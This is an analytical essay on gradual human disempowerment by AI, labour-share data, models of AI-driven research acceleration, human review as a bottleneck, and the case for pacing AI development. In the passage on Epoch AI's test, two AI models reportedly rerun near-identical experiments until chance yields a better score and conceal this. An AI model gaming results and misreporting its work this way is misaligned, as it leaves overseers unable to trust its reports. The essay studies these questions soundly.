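Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who lose influence over the economy could protect themselves through the state or through culture, because harm in one of these systems can spread to the others. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could similarly pay for lobbying and persuasion in favour of replacing more of them.

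Protecting people's influence in one area can also weaken it in another. If people live on payments from the state, they depend on its goodwill, and it can use that dependence to pressure them. If the state protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more power over the state would help, but it would also make government more sensitive to whatever shapes voters' opinions.

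The same connections could also work in people's favour. Voters can tax companies, and journalists can expose both companies and governments, so people can use influence in one area to recover what they lose in another. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore also depends on the claim that incentives favour replacing people in all three areas. This is plausible for firms and armies, which compete directly. It is less clear for culture, because people can keep preferring human company or human art without being forced out by competitors.

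### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live as well as before or better, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even though the economy is rich.

A simple calculation shows how prosperity can hide a relative loss. Suppose that people direct 60 of every 100 units of spending in an economy and machines direct the other 40 as investment. Human-directed spending grows by 3% a year and machine-directed investment by 30%. After t years, people's share is

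60 × 1.03<sup>t</sup> / (60 × 1.03<sup>t</sup> + 40 × 1.30<sup>t</sup>).

| Year | People spend | Machines invest | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 70 | 149 | 32% |
| 10 | 81 | 551 | 13% |

Machines overtake people as the main source of demand before the end of the second year. After ten years people spend a third more than at the start, and most would probably say life had improved.

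The relative loss becomes absolute if people and machines need the same scarce resource. If the supply of electricity is fixed, and people and machines spend the same fraction of their budgets on it, then people's share of the electricity equals their share of total spending, which falls from 60% to 13% over ten years. By then they have a third more money but almost 80% less electricity. Total electricity production would have to grow by about 17% a year to keep their supply level.

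The growth rates are invented, and the gap between them could not last in an ordinary economy. Firms invest because they expect to sell something, and if the final customers are people, investment cannot grow faster than their spending for long. The example therefore assumes that machines largely produce for other machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite such a scenario from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies trade mainly with each other until they have no commercial reason to protect people.

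If that happened, users would decide what gets built in a shrinking part of technology. Firms would still compete for people's 81 units, so users would still influence phones, bicycles and kitchens, perhaps with more choice than ever. They would have little influence over which chips, power stations and lines of research received the other 551 units. People could easily believe they still had control over technology as a whole, because the products they see every day would reflect their preferences.

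AI agents that shop for people make it harder to tell human spending from machine spending. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. Someone who tells an agent to buy a particular kettle has made the choice, but if they ask for "a good kettle", the agent decides what counts as good, and kettle makers have a reason to design for the agent's criteria. Spending statistics would record the same household purchase in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the scale of unsupervised AI spending, which would at least separate purchases that a person reviewed from those that nobody reviewed.

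### Pay and employment in 2026

American workers are receiving a smaller share of what the economy produces. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), pay and benefits came to 52.7% of the output of US nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports a share of 63.9% in early 2000. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports 49.6% on a different measure, which covers the whole economy but only employees.

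These figures fit the first step of the argument, but they are weak evidence that AI caused the fall. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, dated the start of the decline to 2001. The fall has been especially steep over the past year. Part of the long decline comes from changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital. For the rest, Barr mentioned technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power for workers. Only the first is the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe.

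Workers have not become poorer on average. Over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours worked rose by 0.2% and hourly pay by 0.7% after inflation, while output rose by 2.6%. Workers' loss is therefore only relative to output, and it is very small. The labour share also measures income, not who makes decisions, so it could fall a long way while people kept control of companies and governments.

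The evidence on jobs is mixed. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes Barr as seeing "relatively little displacement" so far, but also signs that AI is replacing some younger, less experienced workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in the total number employed. However, Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI may explain part of the pattern. None of these studies shows that human work is becoming unnecessary, but they give a reason to watch entry-level jobs, where people learn the skills they would later need to supervise AI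 systems.

### Owning the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of the paper, argues that somebody will own the machines even if wages disappear. By default, income from capital goes to human owners, and AI systems can invest it for them. Competition gives nobody an obvious reason to let AI systems own property, since a person can compete just as well by letting an AI make money unsupervised and keeping the profits. The 551 units in the spending example would then belong to people, and calling them machine-directed would be misleading.

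This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its wealth, but it is much less reassuring for ordinary people. The wealthiest tenth of American households own nearly three quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half own about 2%, according to the Federal Reserve survey that EconoTimes cites. If people owned the machines in the same proportions, the bottom half would have a claim on about 11 of the 551 units. According to the critique, this is correct, and power is likely to end up with a small number of people instead of with AI.

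Existing wealth may not be safe either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution far richer than the entrepreneurs who overtook it. Owners can also lose control of what they still own in name. The British tax office collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money. British monarchs lost their powers partly through open conflict. Charles I fought a civil war over them and was beheaded. Owners who notice that they are losing control may likewise fight back.

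### Living on redistribution

States could tax the machines and pay everybody an income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests people could easily impose a tax of more than 50% on any wages AI systems earn. Suppose the government takes half of the 551 units in year ten of the example and gives the money to people. They then direct about 356 of 632 units, or 56% of all spending, nearly the share they began with. This calculation ignores any slowdown the tax would have caused. Redistribution can therefore restore almost all of people's influence as buyers.

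But about 77% of their spending money would now come from the government. Oil states show the risk, since they also get most of their revenue from something other than their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, warns that states living on AI revenue would lose their incentive to look after citizens, as it says happened in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It exaggerates in saying that most people in these countries live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent a good deal of oil money on public jobs and services while allowing citizens little say in government, so their citizens are closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute.

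Norway is a counterexample, since it has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. But it was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, which supports *Position*'s advice to pass such taxes early, while governments still have reasons to want them. A payment that voters secured while the state needed them could last a long time, but only if courts and officials kept enforcing it against a government that no longer needed voters.

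### An AI representative for everyone

If each person had an AI agent that faithfully pursued that person's interests, people might not personally need to keep up with the machines. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such agents. A later essay by one of these researchers, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, explains why the agents would not be enough.

Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could usually afford better ones. A person suing a large company today already faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. A cheap personal model might have no chance of outwitting a system with thousands of times more computing power. Companies could also design their agents to share information and act together, whereas millions of personal agents would all have different goals.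 The essay concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

However, AI representatives might make coordination easier. Customers rarely negotiate with a manufacturer together because organising them takes too long, but their agents could form a buyers' group in seconds. One reader's comment on the essay proposes that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative and have all the representatives debate in something like an enormous parliament. This would answer the objection about unequal computing power and extend political equality, provided that the government also limited the agents that companies and rich people used elsewhere.

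### Good advice and the ability to refuse it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because human decisions are often selfish or incompetent. People might get more of what they want by deciding less themselves. The essay also questions how the leaders of the main states and AI companies could lose power if honest AI advisers warned them in time. It predicts that these leaders would cooperate, because there are only a few dozen of them. Its guess is that all humans losing power despite a solution to the technical problem of alignment is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

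Good advice improves one part of control, the match between results and intentions, but it doesn't ensure that outcomes still depend on people's choices or that people can revise them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment if people keep real decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A city council that lets an AI plan its bus routes is still in control if it can reject the plan and someone else could run the buses. If only the AI understands the network, the council's approval is a formality, even if the bus service is good.

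AI advice can also change what people want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the assistants shift the values expressed in a team's work, and these teams outperform people working alone, important work could drift away from human values even with a person on every team.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also builds a stronger version of the theory it criticises. In this version, there are about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. Many people choose AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, and they come to believe that handing over control is harmless. Those who disagree use AI less, so they lose wealth and influence. Honest advice is available throughout, but too few people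 want it. Users who tried GPT-4o's flattering update liked it, which makes this part of the story believable, although they were rating single answers, not deciding who should run the economy.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that every feedback loop in the version by Kulveit and colleagues makes matters worse. Real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and sometimes reverse a trend. Jedlička even expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society before the technology arrives.

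A backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure helped decide the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to Reuters. Voters can therefore still push back, though one election does not show that their votes will change what companies build. Kulveit and colleagues do not rule out resistance, and they recommend limits on AI autonomy and ownership, but they expect firms and countries to evade limits that cost them a lot.

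How well resistance works depends largely on when it starts. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that because the problems would develop slowly, society can respond as they appear, with better knowledge and help from AI. This is reasonable for problems that become visible while people still have the power to act on them. In the spending example, though, people get richer every year and would see no sign of trouble in their own budgets. The damage may become obvious only when most of them have lost their jobs and a strike would stop very little.

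## What sets the pace of progress when machines do the research

The faster technology changes, the less time people have to notice that they are losing influence and do something about it. In economists' standard model, the pace of progress depends on the number of researchers, so they can use it to work out what would change if machines did the research.

### How research turns into knowledge

The model comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. If A is the stock of useful knowledge and L is the number of researchers, knowledge grows at the rate

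dA/dt = c L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>φ</sup>.

The constant c stands for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects further discovery. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. When it is negative, each new discovery takes more work because the easy ones have already been made, an effect known as fishing out.

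Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, g = c L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>φ−1</sup>. This stays constant only if the rise in L<sup>λ</sup> exactly offsets the fall in A<sup>φ−1</sup>. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the first rises at λn and the second falls at (1 − φ)g, so in the long run (for φ below 1)

g = λn / (1 − φ).

With λ = 1 and φ = −2, a research workforce that grows by 3% a year makes knowledge grow by 1% a year. These values are realistic, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate for 1930 to 2015 that corresponds to a φ of −2.1 when λ is 1.

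The formula includes the growth rate of the number of researchers, but not the number itself. If a government doubled the research workforce once, knowledge would eventually be 26% higher than otherwise, but its growth would fall back to 1% a year. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a richer model, where saving and research spending mostly set the level of technology and population growth drives its long-run growth. Progress is biologically paced in the sense that the number of researchers can ultimately grow only as fast as the population, although a country can move more of its people into research for a while.

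If research labour doubles every year instead, n is about 69% (the natural logarithm of 2) and long-run growth is about 23%. Starting from 1%, growth reaches about 2% after one year, 14% after five and nearly 23% after ten. Progress that would have taken a century at the old pace takes just under nine years.

### When better AI adds researchers

Improvements in AI can themselves increase the research workforce. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the usual way of modelling this. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for research. If AI systems do all the work, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them, then L = CA and

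dA/dt = c C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>λ+φ</sup>.

If λ + φ is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady rate even without new chips. Above 1, growth accelerates, and below 1, it dies away unless computing power keeps growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the photocopier as an example of a feedback loop that died away. The Xerox 914 of 1959 saved researchers, including those designing the next photocopier, trips to the library, but it didn't save them enough time to sustain the loop.

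Something like the accelerating case may have happened before. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that for most of the past million years the world's population grew faster the larger it was. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. This feedback loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it because people can spend wealth on chips to run more AI researchers.

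Whether the loop would speed up progress depends on how quickly ideas for better software run out. With the values for the whole economy, λ + φ is −1, so the loop would fade. AI software seems to be easier to improve. Chan and colleagues use a measure called the returns to research effort, which in this model is λ/(1 − φ) and has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research. If these values lasted and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise.

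Taken literally, the accelerating case predicts infinite efficiency on a definite date, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that efficiency could become infinite only if it shrank towards zero quickly enough. Suppose that each generation doubles the speed of research. If the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. But if every generation takes at least three months, there can be no more than four a year, and efficiency could still grow sixteenfold each year but would never become infinite. The pace of progress therefore depends heavily on the shortest possible generation time, which includes any checks that people insist on making.

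### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the model to technology as a whole. They estimated in 2025 that the cost of running an AI system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power for running AI systems grew 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year, while the human research workforce grows by about 4%. They describe the AI growth as 600 times faster, since a 25-fold increase is 2,400%, or 600 times 4%, but comparing annual percentages exaggerates the difference. At the continuous rates that the growth model uses, AI research effort still grows about 80 times as fast.

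They think AI research effort will probably match that of all human researchers within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. They give two scenarios for the ten years after that.

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | No further growth | 1,000-fold growth |
| AI speeds up its own software progress | No | Yes |
| Growth in AI research effort | 5-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
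| Total over the decade | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that achieving a century of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort. Research effort grows by far more than that even in the paper's conservative scenario, which would yield more than 300 years' worth of progress. The paper then raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

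The weakest part of this forecast is the value of λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse use ¾, so a ten-million-fold increase in researchers speeds up discovery by a factor of about 180,000 before fishing out. But the estimate comes from a period in which the research workforce grew only about twentyfold, and nobody has observed what happens when millions of researchers join a field at once. The researchers may run out of separate things to do and have to wait for each other's results. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this in a footnote, using a version of the model in which progress rises with the logarithm of research effort. The same ten-million-fold increase then raises annual growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, a factor of about thirteen, again before fishing out. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" on these assumptions.

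### Work that thinking cannot shorten

All these calculations assume that research consists of thinking, but some of it is waiting. Suppose a project takes ten months, two of which go on work that AI cannot shorten, such as growing cells or waiting for a permit. If a share f of the time is fixed and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s),

which can never exceed 1/f. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

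| Speed-up of the other eight months | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 2.8 months | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 2.1 months | 4.8 times |
| Unlimited | 2 months | 5 times |

If a fifth of research time cannot be shortened, research never becomes more than five times as fast, however clever the machines are.

The fixed part differs from field to field, and in AI research it is mostly computing. Developers need chips to test ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Whether they have to is unclear, because small experiments sometimes predict what will work at a larger scale. More chips require more factories and electricity. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the largest training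 runs to grow by another factor of 10,000 before they met limits on power and other inputs, probably within a decade.

In medicine the fixed part includes manufacturing, trials and regulatory approval. This makes progress uneven, which could be dangerous. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to make, deliver and inject each dose of vaccine. Faster research would then speed up the arrival of new viruses more than the delivery of vaccines against them.

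MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computing could advance quickly even if drug trials did not. This is true, but an average is a poor measure of what people get. A century's worth of new mathematics does not help a patient whose treatment is still in a trial. Their better reply is that the share of work that cannot be sped up can fall. A laboratory with unlimited thinking time would choose its experiments more carefully, learn more from old data and replace some tests with simulations. Robots could eventually build the factories and run the laboratories. If that share halved every year, from 20% to 10% to 5%, the maximum speed-up would rise from fivefold to tenfold to twentyfold.

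How fast that share is falling may therefore matter more than its size today. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the conditions for an explosion from the speed at which AI is automating research. Most earlier models start by assuming full automation, whereas people can already observe the speed of automation.

More automation may not always speed up progress, though. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) simulates research in which new knowledge comes from combining old ideas. In the simulation, researchers who get a lot of help from AI combine ideas that are closer together, and beyond a certain level of automation this slows the growth of knowledge. If this also happens in real research, faster laboratories would not fix it.

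### What happened in 2026

Mathematics has no laboratories, factories or patients, and a computer can check a finished proof, so the model predicts that AI will speed it up early. Early in 2026 the effect was modest. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems", with about fifty solved and six hundred to go. By autumn AI was solving some of the hardest problems. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the proof was in a computer-checkable language by the next day. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes an AI proof, released by OpenAI the same month, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem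 about how hard it is to find approximate solutions.

AI research is a harder case because new methods must be tested in expensive experiments. The clearest sign of acceleration comes from a study inside Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the abilities of AI systems were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several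 plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubling of speed isn't enough to show whether it will compound, because it is consistent with both the early stage of an explosion and the second row of a table like the one above, where AI has sped up most of the work and the remaining part is about to take up most of the time.

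In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

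These statements conflict less than they seem to. Google released more Gemini 4 models after Argon, so the interview partly covers newer work. AI can also be a major cause of progress without making progress faster than before, if other sources of progress are declining. Still, the October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it included measurements, while the interview offered a general judgment from an executive with products to promote.

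*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could carry out a whole research project alone. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips to develop a new training method. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol mostly copied older techniques and achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither was open about it. Two newer models could not match the human method's results either, although they had probably seen it in their training data.

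This was a test of one invention. It does not contradict METR's findings, because AI can speed up a research team considerably by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the ideas and judge the results. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others had achieved in eight hours with an older model, Opus 4.6. Their task was to make a training program run faster, and success on such a task is easy to measure. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research also measure success easily, and so reveal little about work where the goal itself is unclear. So far the evidence supports a real speed-up at Anthropic, but people still do a part of the work that could limit how far it goes.

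### People as the pacemaker

Human review could limit progress more strictly than any laboratory. Suppose a person has to check every new result, and checking takes a tenth of the time that producing the result used to take. Each reviewer can then do the work of ten earlier researchers, but adding more AI systems doesn't speed up progress, because their results still have to wait for review. In the model with λ = 1 and φ = −2, the growth of knowledge jumps from 1% to 10% a year, drops to 3% after ten years and eventually returns to its original 1%, because the number of reviewers grows no faster than the number of researchers did before. Knowledge ends up about 2.2 times as high as it would have been without AI.

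Human review slows research, and it holds back more progress as AI improves. With the same reviewers, a company that checks one result in ten can get through ten times as many results as a company that checks them all. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the first company to automate AI research stands to gain a decisive advantage, which gives all of them a strong incentive to take people out of the process. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that people at leading AI companies already increasingly use AI to write the tests and check the code, as well as to write the code itself. Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise they need to find mistakes in it, so their reviews could end up delaying the work without catching errors.

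How much a company loses by removing human review depends on what replaces it. A program can check a mathematical proof, so people mainly need to confirm that the proof establishes the statement they meant. Epoch AI's researchers had no such program and had to examine each result themselves. Without their review, a method that did not work and another that mostly copied older techniques might have passed for discoveries, and the next round of research could have built on both.

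Something can also set the pace of progress without giving anyone control over it. A drug trial takes as long as patients' bodies take to respond, which nobody chose. A manager who approves every new AI system after a week's delay slows progress by a week each time, but has no control over what gets built unless they can refuse. Kavukcuoglu said that people would keep oversight of self-improvement at Google. This could mean that a person approves each important change before the work continues, or that someone reads a summary afterwards, which would not delay the work.

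## Whether the pace can be slowed or set on purpose

If human review can slow progress, people can in principle choose its pace, but they also need to know when slowing it would do more good than harm. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, explained why this knowledge tends to come too late. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. When cars were new, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem they caused was dust from untarred roads.

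### A shorter time to act

Suppose a technology's harms become clear 12 years after its launch, and it becomes too entrenched to change 20 years after launch. That leaves people eight years to do something about the harms. If everything happens ten times as fast, they have about ten months.

The real situation could be worse, because some harms take a fixed time to appear. Suppose that five of the 12 years are the time a disease takes to develop in the technology's users. If everything else happens ten times as fast, the technology is entrenched after two years, but the harm becomes clear only after 5.7. Once change is 2.6 times as fast as before, people have no time to act between learning of the harm and the technology becoming entrenched.

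Institutions add their own delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares their slowness to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, the length of one US presidential term, AI models went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

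Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that are easy to correct later and to keep alternatives available, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. For AI, this might mean releasing a model only through a service that its developer can shut down. Slowing down is another answer, since it gives people longer to learn about a technology before they depend on it.

### Reasons to slow down

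Supporters of slowing down want time for safety research, institutions and public consent. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should continue improving their models, but more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes a pause, which halts progress and resumes it later, from pacing, which sets a speed and adjusts it as security and institutions improve. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants a much longer delay than Amodei. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposes to put off superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

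In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) bases part of his argument on consent. He writes that overwhelming majorities want slower and more careful AI development, and that humanity as a whole should decide whether to build systems it might permanently lose control of. Such a decision needs public debate and negotiations between states, which take years.

Extra time for safety research is useful only if somebody does the research, and companies could also do more of it without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between improving its models, safety research and serving customers. If the company shifts computing power from serving customers to safety research early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower,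 without delaying any new capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. But the starting risks are assumptions, and the model limits how long any capability can wait, so it is of little use for judging a delay until 2040. A remaining risk of 51% would also be a strong reason to look for a better approach.

### Reasons not to

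Opponents of slowing down worry that a less careful rival will take the lead. Amodei gives this as a reason not to stop altogether, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this matters more than its research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly replaces staff, so a country with more computing power could slow down and later speed up again. This reply is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate.

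Slowing down could also concentrate power. An authority that can stop any developer has to know where the large computers are and be able to have them switched off, and it could use the same powers to favour one company or keep the best systems for itself. But fast progress can also concentrate power in whichever company or state gets ahead. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project's plan would spread power across more companies and countries, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

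A third worry is that unused computing power builds up during a pause. If the computing power available to developers grows 2.5-fold a year, then after a two-year ban on training larger models, they can train the next model with 6.25 times as much as the last one. Without the ban, they would probably have trained several models in between, and people could have learned from each of them. Lifting the ban gradually would avoid most of this jump. Limiting chip production would too, but it would also leave less computing power for harmless uses.

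### Weighing growth against survival

The most emotive reason against delay is that people will die waiting for cures that AI could have found. Charles Jones, whose 1995 model ties progress to the number of researchers, gives a simple way to compare such benefits with the risk of extinction. In the basic model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, people choose how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Consumption per person grows at rate g to

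c = c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>,

and humanity survives with probability e<sup>−δT</sup>, where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. People should keep running the AI until

v(c) = g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth $250,000 by a typical estimate and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money.

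Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below the threshold of 6, so they should not run the AI at all. Even at 1%, they should stop after four and a half years if extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster as people get richer.

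Jones says the 1% and 2% are made up. The model is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on those numbers and on what AI provides. In a second version, where the risk comes only once, at the start, people should accept up to a 4.9% chance of extinction if AI only speeds up growth, but up to 29% if it also halves the death rate. The second figure is higher because longer lives keep their value when extra consumption no longer adds much.

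In the basic model, the chance of surviving until consumption has grown k-fold is k<sup>−δ/g</sup>, so it depends only on the ratio of yearly extinction risk (δ) to growth (g). At 10% growth and 1% yearly risk, doubling living standards carries a 6.7% chance of extinction. If slowing down halves both growth and yearly risk, the chance is still 6.7%, and people get rich later. If it halves growth but cuts yearly risk to a quarter, the chance falls to 3.4%. Slowing down therefore improves the odds of surviving to a given living standard only if it reduces yearly risk by a larger proportion than growth. Safety research could make this happen, but Jones leaves it out. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include it and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found cases in which a pause is best.

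### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers how long to wait while AI becomes safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient deciding on a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing nothing has a cost too. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it succeeds. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

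(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it doesn't show whether waiting a year is worthwhile. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay is worth it on Bostrom's terms if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom's model uses a higher death rate, 2.5% a year, to match the 40 years that people have left, so the delay would have to lower that chance by up to 2.5 points. Safety research might well achieve this in a year if it is making good progress, but if it is making none, the delay leads to more deaths without reducing the risk.

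Assuming that safety improves over time, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. The delay is shorter if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He mainly recommends moving quickly until a capable system exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely, since researchers learn most from studying the actual system. This makes technical sense, but the pause would come when the system is most valuable to its owner and when rivals have most reason to catch up. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

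Bostrom's calculations count only people who are already alive. Counting future generations, which he leaves for later work, would make extinction a far greater loss. Even among people alive today, someone who is 85 or seriously ill has more reason to want superintelligence soon than a healthy 20-year-old does. Public support for slowing down, which Aguirre relies on, would therefore not mean that delay is in everyone's interest.

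### When one company waits

A single company can delay its own models, but it has much less influence over when the world first gets a new capability. Suppose the leading company would reach some capability on 1 January and its closest rival would reach it on 15 January. If the leader pauses for six weeks, it gets there on 12 February, but the rival still gets there on 15 January, so the world gets the capability two weeks later than it would have. In general, a pause by the leader delays a new capability by the length of the pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. A pause by a company that isn't leading doesn't delay it at all.

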